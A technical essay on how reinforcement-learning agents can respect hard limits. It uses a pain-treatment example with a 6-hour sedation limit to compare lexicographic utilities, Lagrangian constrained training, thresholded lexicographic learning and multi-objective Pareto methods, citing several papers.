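Here ≿ means "at least as good as" and ≈ means "equally good". If *q* ranks between *p* and *r*, some gamble between *p* and *r* must be exactly as good as *q*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of a single utility number.

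Let *p* be an ideal drug with 10 points of relief and no sedation, *q* be Mild and *r* be Strong. If Anna's preferences satisfy continuity, then for some α strictly between 0 and 1 she is indifferent between Mild and a gamble that gives her the ideal drug with probability α and Strong otherwise. If she refuses any chance of a breach, no such α exists, because she prefers Mild to the gamble whenever α is below 1 and prefers the ideal drug to Mild when α equals 1.

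A single reward cannot represent preferences like these. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward that depends only on the current step can capture a goal exactly when the preferences behind it satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over through time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals in which some values are incomparable or incommensurable. For Anna, relief and a breach are incommensurable because no amount of one makes up for the other.

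Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy the three axioms of utility theory other than continuity if and only if a list of utilities represents them, with lotteries compared in lexicographic order. In this order, a later utility on the list matters only when all earlier ones are equal.

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a case where two are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom concerns an unsafe outcome *o*†:

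$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \quad \text{for all safe lotteries } p, q \text{ and every } \varepsilon > 0$$

In words, any chance of an unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Continuity still holds for comparisons among safe lotteries, the other three axioms hold throughout, and at least two safe outcomes are assumed to differ in value. Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when they can be represented by a two-number utility of the following form. The first number, risk, is 0 for every safe outcome and −1 for every unsafe one. The second is the outcome's ordinary utility if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. A lottery's average risk number is then minus its probability of an unsafe outcome. If a day above 6 hours counts as unsafe, Anna's options rank as follows.

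| Policy, from best to worst | Risk | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| New drug, with a breach on one day in ten | −0.1 | 9 |
| Strong on 60% of days, None on the rest | −0.6 | 0 |
| Strong | −1 | 0 |

The relief column counts only relief on days within the limit. Here the designer gives priority to avoiding breaches of that limit. If the designer gave priority to minimizing hours of sedation instead, the option None would win with 0 hours, and Anna's relief would never affect the choice.

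Safety First can rank policies that all sometimes break the limit, which a utility of minus infinity cannot do. It picks the policy with the lowest probability of a breach but, like a chance constraint, ignores the size of the breach. In the version for sequences of events, an unsafe event fixes the value of the whole sequence, so after a breach at noon the assistant has no reason to prevent further sedation that day or to treat any pain.

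Average constraints depart further from utility theory because they violate independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues give an example with four possible histories, and the treatments produce the same reversal. Under an average limit of 6 hours of sedation, None is acceptable and Strong is not, so None ranks higher. Mixing None half and half with itself changes nothing, but mixing Strong half and half with None gives Strong on half of all days, with an average of 5 hours of sedation and 5 points of relief. This mixture is within the limit and ranks above None.

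This difference affects the policies an agent should learn. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem with lexicographic rewards, all of them discounted, always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Under an average constraint, as in Szepesvári's example, the agent may have to randomise, with probabilities that depend on where it starts.

### What a single reward can and cannot rank

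For a large class of goals, if no weighted sum of relief and sedation has the right effect, no other reward does either. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on several rewards. They prove that if a single reward, defined on the same states and actions, gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

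They also show that no single reward reproduces a lexicographic order if at least two of the rewards are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A single reward also cannot reproduce the rule "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

These results concern the whole ranking of policies. If a designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to come out best, some reward always achieves this. For Anna, the designer could give 1 point for choosing Mild and 0 for anything else, but would have to know in advance that Mild is the right choice. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

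With a penalty of 7 points for breaching Anna's limit, Mild scores 4, Strong 3 and None 0. Mild correctly ranks first, but an assistant that has not yet discovered Mild will choose Strong over None. With a penalty above 10, the three treatments rank correctly. But if the assistant can also alternate between treatments, no penalty reproduces her full ranking. Even with a penalty of 1,000, a policy that gives Strong on 0.4% of days and Mild on the others scores slightly above None, although it breaks her limit once or twice a year.

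*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal and determines, for every pair, whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. An ordinary discounted reward can only value policies continuously, so a slight change in the policy changes its value slightly, whereas a hard constraint needs the value to jump when the policy begins to violate it.

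A designer can express a utility function like Anna's by giving each whole episode any score and averaging the scores. Subramani and colleagues show that this method still cannot express the aim of making an event happen with at least a given probability while being indifferent to any higher probability. If the score rewards the event, a higher probability is always better. A chance constraint is an aim of this kind, since a patient who tolerates a breach on 5% of days may not care whether the figure is 5% or 2%.

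Some lexicographic orders cannot be represented even by an arbitrary table that assigns one number to each policy. Suppose the order ranks treatment policies by risk first and then by relief, and the assistant gives Strong with some probability and otherwise either None or Mild. For each probability below 1, there are two policies with equal risk but different relief, so their numbers must differ, leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different probabilities cannot overlap, because both policies with the lower risk must rank above both with the higher risk. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such table can exist.

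Logical formulas alone are a poor substitute. A designer can write "sedation never exceeds 6 hours" in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, and rank policies by the probability that the statement holds. But Subramani and colleagues note that a formula is either true or false, so it cannot strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. A formula that separates Strong from None and Mild cannot also rank Mild above None.

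Several rewards, each with a lower bound, can express more than a weighted sum can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considers a designer who has sorted deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Some set of rewards and lower bounds separates the two groups, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted state-action frequencies as an unacceptable one. This takes at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. In one example, a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in two states. No single reward makes exactly these policies optimal, but two lower bounds can require the agent to take one of the actions neither too rarely nor too often.

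The result covers separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but not choosing the best acceptable policy. The rewards it needs may also be artificial quantities that mean nothing to a patient. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of their 17 formalisms are too hard to optimise in general, and they restrict their comparison to policies that depend only on the current state.

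### The objection from tiny risks

Strict priority has the unwelcome consequence that a tiny difference in risk outweighs any amount of relief. Suppose a drug gives Anna 10 points of relief and 2 hours of sedation, except that on one day in a billion it causes more than 6 hours. Under Safety First, she should prefer None and stay in pain every day of her life. If every option carries some risk, the assistant has to choose the least risky one, even if the difference is one in a billion and choosing it means giving up all of her relief. Two real treatments will almost never have exactly equal risks, so relief would almost never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

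Perhaps Anna meant only that no relief could make up for a day above 6 hours. Her original utility function, which equals relief or −1 for a breach, already expresses this. Its expected value satisfies continuity, and maximizing it means accepting the drug with the one-in-a-billion risk. She would need to treat a breach as infinitely bad only if she meant the stricter claim that no relief could justify any chance of such a day.

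Most people who hold the weaker view will accept some small risk, and the largest risk they accept implies a finite penalty. If Anna would switch from Mild to a drug with 10 points of relief only if its risk were at most one in a million, then her penalty for a breach is about 6 million points. A penalty of that size represents her choice, but it would be extremely hard to train with, and Anna would have to judge how much a one-in-a-million risk matters to her.

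She may find it easier to state a tolerance, such as a 5% chance of a breach on any day. This brings back the reversals of the average constraint. The drug that breaks her limit on one day in ten fails the test, so None ranks above it. But choosing between the drug and None with equal probability lowers the risk to 5%, which passes, and gives more relief than None. The best policy may therefore be random again. A policy with a 5.1% risk would fail, however much more relief it gave than one with a 5% risk.

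Another remedy is to treat nearly equal risks as ties, but doing this pair by pair can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and three drugs have risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6%, with 4, 6 and 8 points of relief. The 0.8% drug beats the 0% drug because their risks count as tied and it gives more relief. The 1.6% drug beats the 0.8% drug for the same reason. But the 0% drug beats the 1.6% drug, because their risks differ by more than the margin. Measuring every drug against the lowest available risk avoids the cycle. Here it rules out the 1.6% drug and leaves the other two to be compared on relief. Thresholded lexicographic learning instead uses a fixed threshold and treats all policies that meet it as tied on risk. Both methods require the designer to know how much risk Anna will accept, which can't be inferred from her limit of 6 hours.

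## Encoding a stated limit when one policy is trained

Suppose Anna has stated her limit of 6 hours correctly, and the assistant has to learn one policy for her. In a constrained Markov decision process, each policy π has an expected reward *J*_R(π), here the mean relief, and an expected cost *J*_C(π), here the mean sedation. With *d* as the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

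### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training folds the limit into the objective with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The policy should make *L* large and the multiplier should make it small. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate its mean reward and mean cost.
2. Change the policy slightly to raise *J*_R − λ*J*_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with relief minus λ times sedation as the reward.
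3. Replace λ with λ + α(*J*_C − *d*), where α is a small step size, or with zero if the result is negative.

The multiplier therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is inside it.

Suppose training settles at a policy π\* and a multiplier λ\*, where π\* maximises *L* for that multiplier. The mean cost of π\* must be within the limit, or λ would still be rising. Either λ\* is zero or the mean cost is exactly *d*, or λ would still be falling. For any policy π within the limit, it follows that

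$$J_R(\pi) \;\le\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big) \;\le\; J_R(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big) \;=\; J_R(\pi^*)$$

The first inequality holds because π has a cost of at most *d*, and the second because π\* maximises *L*. The final equality holds because either λ\* or the unused part of the limit is zero. So no policy within the limit earns more reward than π\*. The second inequality requires π\* to maximise *L* over all policies at λ\*, but an agent that uses a neural network may find only a local optimum.

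Training may also never converge. Suppose the assistant gives Strong with probability *p* and None otherwise, so mean relief and mean sedation are both 10*p*. The slope of *L* with respect to *p* is 10(1 − λ), and the solution is *p* = 0.6 with λ = 1. Training runs as follows when *p* and λ both start at zero, with step sizes of 0.01 for *p* and 0.05 for λ.

| Round | Probability of Strong | Multiplier | Mean sedation (hours) |
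|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 6.0 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.89 | 6.2 |
| 27 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.0 |

The policy reaches the right probability in round 6, but the multiplier is still zero, so nothing stops *p* from rising further. Mean sedation stays above the limit for the next 14 rounds. By round 20 the multiplier is almost twice its correct value, and *p* falls too far. The cycle repeats about every 28 rounds. Sedation averages 6 hours over a full cycle, but the policy that Anna gets depends on when the designer stops training. Dividing both step sizes by ten would slow the cycle without making the swings smaller.

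Real problems are less regular, but the trouble has the same cause. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the policy and multiplier updates influence each other, so an error in either can make training diverge. They replaced the constraint handling in their own algorithm, which has no multipliers, with Lagrangian training, and the constraint costs became unstable on simulated walking robots. This test was hard because the policy had to serve every weighting of the objectives, and the right multiplier differs between weightings. A policy for a single patient needs only one multiplier per limit. They also cite Lagrangian methods with better guarantees, including one with a proven rate of convergence and one that ensures the trained policy violates no constraints when it is evaluated.

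All these guarantees concern the mean cost, so individual days can still exceed 6 hours. They hold even when the environment is random, because the mean already accounts for that randomness. However, randomness makes the mean harder to estimate, and errors in the estimate directly affect the multiplier. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary value networks usually estimate costs with large biases, which makes limits hard to meet. They switched to networks that predict several quantiles of the total cost, and averaged the quantiles to estimate the mean.

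If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows without bound. Relief then counts for less and less relative to sedation, and the assistant ends up only minimising sedation.

### Training on a daily limit

To enforce Anna's limit every day, the designer can again assign a cost of 1 to each day that breaks it and set *d* to zero. The multiplier then never falls, because the share of days that break the limit cannot be negative. It rises until the penalty outweighs the reward gained by breaking the limit, which removes the cycle.

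The rarer the breaches, the longer this takes. If a drug gives 10 points of relief and breaks the limit with probability *q*, the multiplier, like a fixed penalty, must exceed 6/*q* before Mild scores higher. The multiplier rises by α*q* in each round with the drug, so the assistant needs about 6/(α*q*²) rounds to give the drug up. With α = 0.1, this is 60 rounds for Strong, which breaks the limit every day, 6,000 for a drug that breaks it one day in ten, and 60 million for one that breaks it one day in a thousand.

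Many of the proofs also don't cover a limit of zero. Kim and colleagues, for example, make a common assumption called Slater's condition, that some policy keeps every cost below its limit by a positive margin. A limit of zero leaves no margin, because no policy can have breaches on fewer than zero days. If the designer allows breaches on 5% of days instead, Mild easily satisfies the condition, but the limit is then only a chance constraint.

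### Capping a value at its limit

Thresholded lexicographic learning ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold, beyond which further improvement does not count. To compare two value vectors **u** and **v**, the agent looks for the most important objective *i* on which the capped values differ:

$$\min(u_i, \tau_i) \ne \min(v_i, \tau_i)$$

Here τᵢ is the threshold of objective *i*. The vector with the higher capped value on that objective ranks higher. If all capped values tie, the ranking depends on the uncapped value of the last objective.

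For Anna, avoiding sedation comes first, with a threshold of −6, and relief comes last.

| Treatment | Sedation as a reward | Capped at −6 | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Mild | −5 | −6 | 4 |
| Strong | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Strong ranks below the other two on the first objective. None and Mild tie on that objective because both are within the limit, so they are compared on relief, and Mild ranks first because it gives more.

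A plain lexicographic method has no cap, so it can't treat all values above a threshold as equal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops two versions. One learns action values and treats actions as tied only if they are within a very small margin of the best. The other trains the policy directly with Lagrangian methods. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) compares both with the thresholded approach. If the top objective were hours of sedation, both versions would push the policy towards None. They would suit Anna if the top objective counted days with more than 6 hours of sedation, since None and Mild both score zero on that.

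Unlike a constrained problem, the thresholded order also ranks policies that miss a limit. If every treatment caused more than 6 hours of sedation, the one with the least would rank first. When several limits can't all be met, their order of importance determines which one is missed. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer could get the same result by solving a series of constrained problems, imposing the most important limit first and adding the others in order until the problem becomes infeasible.

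When the values are expected returns, the cap applies to averages. If the assistant can alternate between treatments, the mixture with 60% Strong has a capped sedation value of −6 and 6 points of relief, so it beats Mild. The thresholded order then encodes a limit on average sedation, as Lagrangian training does.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

In 1998 Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári built the thresholded order into Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. This lets the agent improve its estimates one step at a time, because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

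This reasoning fails when values are capped. Suppose Mild causes 3 hours of sedation in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. The total is 5 hours, so its capped value should be −6, which is acceptable. But the 1998 method stores capped values at every step. It records the afternoon as min(−6, −2) = −6, then adds the morning's −3 and gets −9, as if Mild caused 9 hours of sedation. None still has a value of −6, so the assistant chooses None and leaves Anna in pain.

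Li and Czarnecki (2018) state in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the true capped value is, in general, at least as large as the value from the step-by-step calculation, but the 1998 method treats the two as equal. They add that the learned policy may miss the threshold even when some policy meets it, and that the learned policy can be arbitrarily bad.

Their own version, developed for simulated driving, stores uncapped values and accepts any action whose value is within a fixed slack of the best one. This restores a guarantee that, with discount factor γ, the total loss on an objective is at most the slack divided by 1 − γ. But a slack of 0.1 per step with γ = 0.99 permits a total loss of 10. A slack is also relative to the best achievable value, while Anna's limit is absolute. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate this difference with a traveller who wants to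 arrive at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip and one who has to arrive within 30 minutes.

The designer can avoid the error in the morning-and-afternoon example by adding the hours of sedation so far to the state. This is not enough for limits on an average or a probability. Ding and colleagues show why with their spaceship, which must complete a round trip as fast as possible with a success rate of at least 88%. On each leg, the agent picks one of three actions.

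| Leg | Action | Chance of success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect | 100% | 12 |
| Out | Direct | 90% | 5.5 |
| Out | Teleport | 85% | 0 |
| Back | Indirect | 100% | 10 |
| Back | Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| Back | Teleport | 85% | 0 |

At the far planet, the agent caps the success rates at 88%. This leaves Indirect and Direct tied at 88% and Teleport at 85%, so the agent rules out Teleport. Direct is faster than Indirect, so the agent plans to return by Direct. Given that choice, only going out by Indirect keeps the success rate of the whole trip above 88%. The resulting trip has a success rate of 90% and a mean time of 19.9. Going out by Direct and back by Indirect has the same success rate and a mean time of only 14.5.

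The agent chose the wrong action at the far planet. If it flies out by Direct, 10% of ships never arrive, so about 98% (0.88/0.9) of those that do arrive must get home, and only Indirect is safe enough. But the state at the far planet doesn't record that some ships were lost on the way. The right action there depends on what happens in episodes that never reach that state, and Q-learning has no access to that information.

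Ding and colleagues trained several variants 20 times each. Some variants kept the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) constant, and others gradually reduced it to zero.

| Variant | Fastest policy within the limit | Slower policy within the limit | Policy that breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Basic method, falling learning rate | 0 | 20 | 0 |
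| Penalty for losing the ship | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Penalty, falling learning rate | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, with an extra stop on the direct route out | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Statistics from other episodes | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The falling learning rate removes most of the noise from the estimates, and the basic method then learns the same policy in every run, but it is the slow one. So noise explains why the results were scattered, while the method learns the wrong policy because it bases decisions only on local information. Noise matters more here than in ordinary Q-learning, where easily confused actions have nearly equal value. Near a threshold, a small error can make an unacceptable action look acceptable, and the agent may then choose it because it is faster.

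The penalty helps because the agent keeps a running total of expected rewards, so it can detect the risk of the outward leg on arrival. An extra stop between the risky choice and the possible loss hides that risk again. The last variant also estimates the average return in episodes that don't visit the current state. It finds the best policy in 15 of 20 runs, but in the other five it learns a policy that breaks the limit, which happens less often with the basic method. A user who cares mainly about the limit might reasonably prefer the slow policy.

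Anna's daily limit avoids this problem because whether today is acceptable doesn't depend on other days. An assistant that tracks the day's hours so far has the history it needs to decide which actions could still cause a breach. The per-episode constraint is therefore easier to learn in this respect than an average or chance constraint, even though it is the strictest.

### Thresholds on reaching a goal

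Tercan and Prabhu classify the failures of thresholded Q-learning by type of objective. Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that the method can fail when the thresholded objective accumulates reward during the episode, as sedation does. Tercan and Prabhu add a case in which the thresholded objective is to reach a goal and the other objective gives the agent no incentive to end the episode.

Their example is a small maze. The agent receives a reward *R* on entering the goal, and the less important objective is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour of four steps avoids it. Both routes reach the goal, so the agent should take the detour.

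With discounting, the step into the goal is worth *R*, the step before it γ*R*, and so on. If the threshold is *R*, only the last step meets it. Everywhere else the agent optimizes only for speed, so it walks over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action is worth *R* because the agent could always reach the goal later, so all actions tie and the agent may wander forever.

A slack δ does not solve this either. Next to the goal, the agent must not regard staying put as good enough, which requires δ < *R*(1 − γ). At the start, it must regard the detour as good enough, which requires δ ≥ *R*γ(1 − γ²). Both conditions can hold only if

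$$1 > \gamma + \gamma^2$$

γ must therefore be below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, no slack works, because it would have to be both below 0.01 and at least 0.0197.

A longer maze has bad tiles with large penalties and others with small ones. The agent should detour only around those with large penalties, which lie near the start and near the goal. A single threshold cannot produce this behavior because values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit the first detour also permits every later one. A single slack also fails, because one that permits the last detour permits all the earlier ones. The designer would need a different threshold for each part of the maze.

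### Training the policy directly

Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that avoids action values. It adjusts the policy's parameters along gradients, the directions in which each objective improves fastest. It compares whole returns with the thresholds, so it does not need the Bellman equation.

In each round, the algorithm finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold, or takes the last objective if there is none. It then follows that objective's gradient, but first bends it so that it does not harm the more important objectives. If **a** is the gradient of a more important objective, the update **x** must satisfy

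$$\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert} \ge \sin\Delta$$

The allowed updates form a cone around **a**, and a larger Δ makes the cone narrower. With Δ = 0, an update only has to avoid lowering the important objective to first order. This may not be enough, because steps have finite length, and if the objective curves downwards, even a step in a direction with zero slope lowers it. The algorithm stops when no direction lies in all the cones.

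For Anna, the assistant would first reduce sedation until it was within the limit, then increase relief using only updates that also tend to reduce sedation. This is often too cautious because it keeps pushing sedation further below 6 hours. An optional rule therefore ignores objectives already well past their thresholds.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with small enough steps, the objective being optimised improves and the more important ones do not get worse, until no cautious improvement remains. The proof assumes smooth, concave objectives, which the returns of a neural-network policy generally are not, so the evidence for reinforcement learning is empirical. In a maze where the main objective was to limit penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. When the main objective was to reach the goal, in another maze, 4 of 10 did.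 Thresholded Q-learning fails in both settings, but this method still needs careful testing before anyone relies on it.

A third test used a tree with 32 leaves, each holding a fruit with six nutrients, and the agent had to find the fruit that met the user's thresholds. Thresholded Q-learning failed. The projection method failed with Δ = 0 and succeeded only with a suitable positive Δ, and its performance was sensitive to the value chosen.

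The published algorithm also has trouble in random environments, because the thresholds are meant for expected returns but it checks them against the return of the latest episode. If Mild caused 3 hours of sedation on some days and 7 on others, the assistant would keep switching between reducing sedation and increasing relief. Averaging over many episodes would reduce the switching, but the limit would still apply only to the average.

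### Several objectives under fixed limits

Anna may care about more than relief. Suppose she also wants to keep her appetite, and is willing to trade some relief for it, but still refuses more than 6 hours of sedation. Constrained multi-objective methods handle this by keeping some objectives open to trade and putting limits on others:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \big(J_{R_1}(\pi), \dots, J_{R_N}(\pi)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

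Training on a weighted sum of the open objectives can make one of them worse even if the weights are right. Suppose the gradient for relief is (3, 0) and the gradient for appetite is (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1). A small step in that direction improves relief but reduces appetite, because (−1, 1)·(2, 1) = −1, even though a small step along (1, 2) would improve both. Researchers call this a gradient conflict, and it can leave training stuck at a poor compromise.

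*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) handles cost limits and conflicts between objectives in alternate steps, without using multipliers. If all the estimated costs are within their limits, allowing for a tolerance β, the algorithm computes an update that aims to maximize the smallest weighted improvement among the objectives while staying close to the weighted average of their gradients. If a cost is too high, the algorithm ignores the objectives and takes a step to reduce that cost. At the end, it picks a policy at random from those that passed the cost check.

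For problems with finitely many states and actions, Gu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of this policy exceeds the limit by at most β, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* updates. Halving β therefore takes four times as many updates. With two objectives, 100 combinations of state and action, γ = 0.99 and gradient weights of at most 1, β is at least 800,000/√*T*, so bringing it down to 1 takes at least 640 billion updates. The proof shows that the method works in principle, but it provides little information about a training run of realistic length.

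The gradient estimates are also noisy. If the algorithm computes both the gradients and their weights from the same sample of episodes, their errors are correlated and can bias the combined update. Gu and colleagues reduce this bias by changing the weights gradually from one round to the next.

Kim and colleagues treat the objectives as constraints as well. For each objective *i*, with weight ωᵢ and gradient **g**ᵢ, they calculate the largest improvement *e*ᵢ that a step of the permitted size could bring. With **b**ₖ as the gradient of cost *k*, they then look for the smallest change **x** in the policy's parameters that satisfies

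$$\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} \ge \omega_i e_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad J_{C_k} + \mathbf{b}_k\cdot\mathbf{x} \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

To a first approximation, the update gives each objective a share of its possible improvement and keeps every cost within its limit. If the resulting step is longer than permitted, the algorithm shortens it. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step based only on the costs. For finite problems that meet Slater's condition, Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version converges to a policy that meets every limit and is not dominated by any other policy that does. Their evidence for neural networks is experimental.

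Both groups tested their methods on simulated robots.

| Method | Task | Objectives | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Running robot | Speed, energy use | 1, on head height |
| Gu and colleagues | Hopping robot | 2 or 3, on speed and posture | 1, on energy use |
| Kim and colleagues | Two-legged and four-legged robots | Following commands, energy use | 3, on balance, height and foot contact |
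| Kim and colleagues | One robot reaching goals | Goals reached, energy use | 1, on entering hazards |
| Kim and colleagues | Two robots reaching goals | Goals reached by each robot | 2, one per robot |

Gu and colleagues fix a cost limit per time step, from 0.005 in one test with the running robot to 1.5 for a humanoid, and plot the costs over training. In most tasks they enforce the limit only after 40 of 500 training epochs. This is harmless in a simulator, but on that schedule an assistant that learned by treating Anna would train without enforcing her limit for the first 8% of its epochs.

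Gu and colleagues also compare their method with LP3, an earlier DeepMind method that adjusts constraint weights the way Lagrangian training does. On a walking task with a limit of 1.5, their method scores more than 800 for movement and more than 600 for height, while LP3 scores about 250 for movement and 800 for height. Neither result dominates the other, though Gu and colleagues call theirs significantly better. They suggest that their method does well because it pushes the policy right up to the limit, and that a designer who wants more caution can set a stricter limit.

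Kim and colleagues report that their method satisfied every constraint in all six constrained tasks, while LP3 and another method with multipliers each broke a limit in at least one. Their curves for the walking robots show the mean of five training runs with a shaded band of only a quarter of a standard deviation, so individual runs may vary far more than the band shows. Even where the mean is below the limit, single runs or episodes may have exceeded it.

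Their main performance score has a similar gap. To compute it, they run the trained policy with many weightings of the objectives, discard those that push a cost over its limit, and measure how good the remaining compromises are. A policy can therefore score well and still break the limit for some weightings. A designer who offers Anna a choice between relief and appetite would have to check sedation for each setting she might choose.

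Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the available compromises, because no update is allowed to make an objective worse. Once trained, the policy accepts any weighting of the objectives, but its limits are fixed. If Anna lowered her limit to 4 hours, the assistant would have to train again.

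## Serving limits that are not known during training

A hospital may want to train the treatment assistant once and then use it for patients with different limits. The simplest way is to compute the Pareto front in advance and, when each patient arrives, discard the options she refuses and choose the best of the rest. If the front contains None, Mild and Strong, a patient who refuses more than 4 hours of sedation gets None, Anna gets Mild and Ben gets Strong.

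### Filtering a stored set

This scheme is sound if the set contains the policies that would be chosen under the patient's limits, and if the stored values are accurate and measure the quantities the patient wants to limit.

If sedation is one of the objectives, a complete Pareto front contains the right policies, because any policy that dominates an acceptable one is also acceptable.

Accuracy matters most near the limit. If the assistant records a treatment with 6.3 hours of sedation as 5.8, Anna's filter lets it through. Picking the most attractive of many noisy estimates makes such mistakes more likely.

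Most methods fail the third condition for a patient like Anna, because they store expected returns and her limit applies to every day. Suppose a drug gives 10 points of relief every day, with 4 hours of sedation on 90% of days and 10 hours on the rest. It averages 4.6 hours of sedation, so it passes the filter, although it breaks her limit one day in ten. The algorithm also compares averages earlier, when it builds the set. On average the drug gives more relief than Mild with less sedation, so the algorithm drops Mild. If the designer later checks the daily records and rejects the drug, the only option left for Anna is None.

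When the limit is known, the designer can count the days that break it and require the average count to be zero, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) also recommends for hard constraints. Because the limit here is not known during training, the designer would need a separate counter for each plausible limit, such as days above 4, 6 and 8 hours. A patient with a limit of 7 hours would then have to use the 6-hour counter, which is safe but may rule out treatments she would accept.

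The set may also be incomplete. Many multi-policy methods build it from weighted sums, and no weighted sum selects Mild, so Mild is missing from the set. When the filter removes Strong, only None is left for Anna.

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) notes that this problem disappears if the agent may randomise, because the front then has no dents for weighted sums to miss. But designers often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and with those policies the front can have dents.

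### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation

Röpke and colleagues' algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), searches for the front without relying on weights. It repeatedly picks a point and looks for a policy that beats that point on every objective. Each search is a constrained problem like those in the previous section, with the point's coordinates as the limits. The designer sets a tolerance τ, the smallest improvement worth looking for.

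With the three treatments and a tolerance of 1, the algorithm first maximises each objective alone, which gives Strong for relief and None for sedation. Every other policy on the front must lie between these two policies, with 0 to 10 points of relief and 0 to 10 hours of sedation. The search then runs as follows.

| Search | Required relief | Required sedation | Result | Largest possible gap afterwards |
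|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | None, Strong | 10 |
| 1 | at least 1 | at most 9 | Mild | 5 |
| 2 | at least 5 | at most 9 | no policy | 4 |
| 3 | at least 1 | at most 4 | no policy | 0 |

Finding Mild rules out two regions. Policies that Mild dominates are of no interest, and no policy can beat Mild on both objectives, because the search would have returned it instead. This leaves one rectangle of policies with more relief and more sedation than Mild, and another with less of both. The algorithm searches the larger rectangle first, and if a search fails, it closes that rectangle.

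The last column is an upper bound on how far any undiscovered policy on the front can be from the nearest policy in the set, measured on the objective where they differ most. Röpke and colleagues prove that this bound never rises, and that with a positive tolerance the algorithm brings it down to τ in finitely many searches. If objective *j* has a range of *k*ⱼ tolerances, rounded up, the number of searches is at most

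$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{d} (k_j - 1)$$

For relief and sedation with a tolerance of 1, this is 10² − 9² = 19. Adding three breach counters, each also divided into ten steps, raises it to 10⁵ − 9⁵ = 40,951. Each search may require training a new policy, so covering many possible daily limits this way could take an enormous amount of computation.

A tolerance that is harmless to most users can greatly affect someone with a hard limit. Suppose there is a fourth treatment, Medium, with 6 points of relief and 6.5 hours of sedation, and the tolerance is 2. A version of the search that maximises the sum of the rewards within the limits returns Medium first. The next search allows at most 4.5 hours of sedation, which excludes Mild, so the algorithm never finds Mild. The guarantee still holds, since Mild is within 2 points and 2 hours of Medium. But Anna refuses Medium, so the filter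 leaves her with None.

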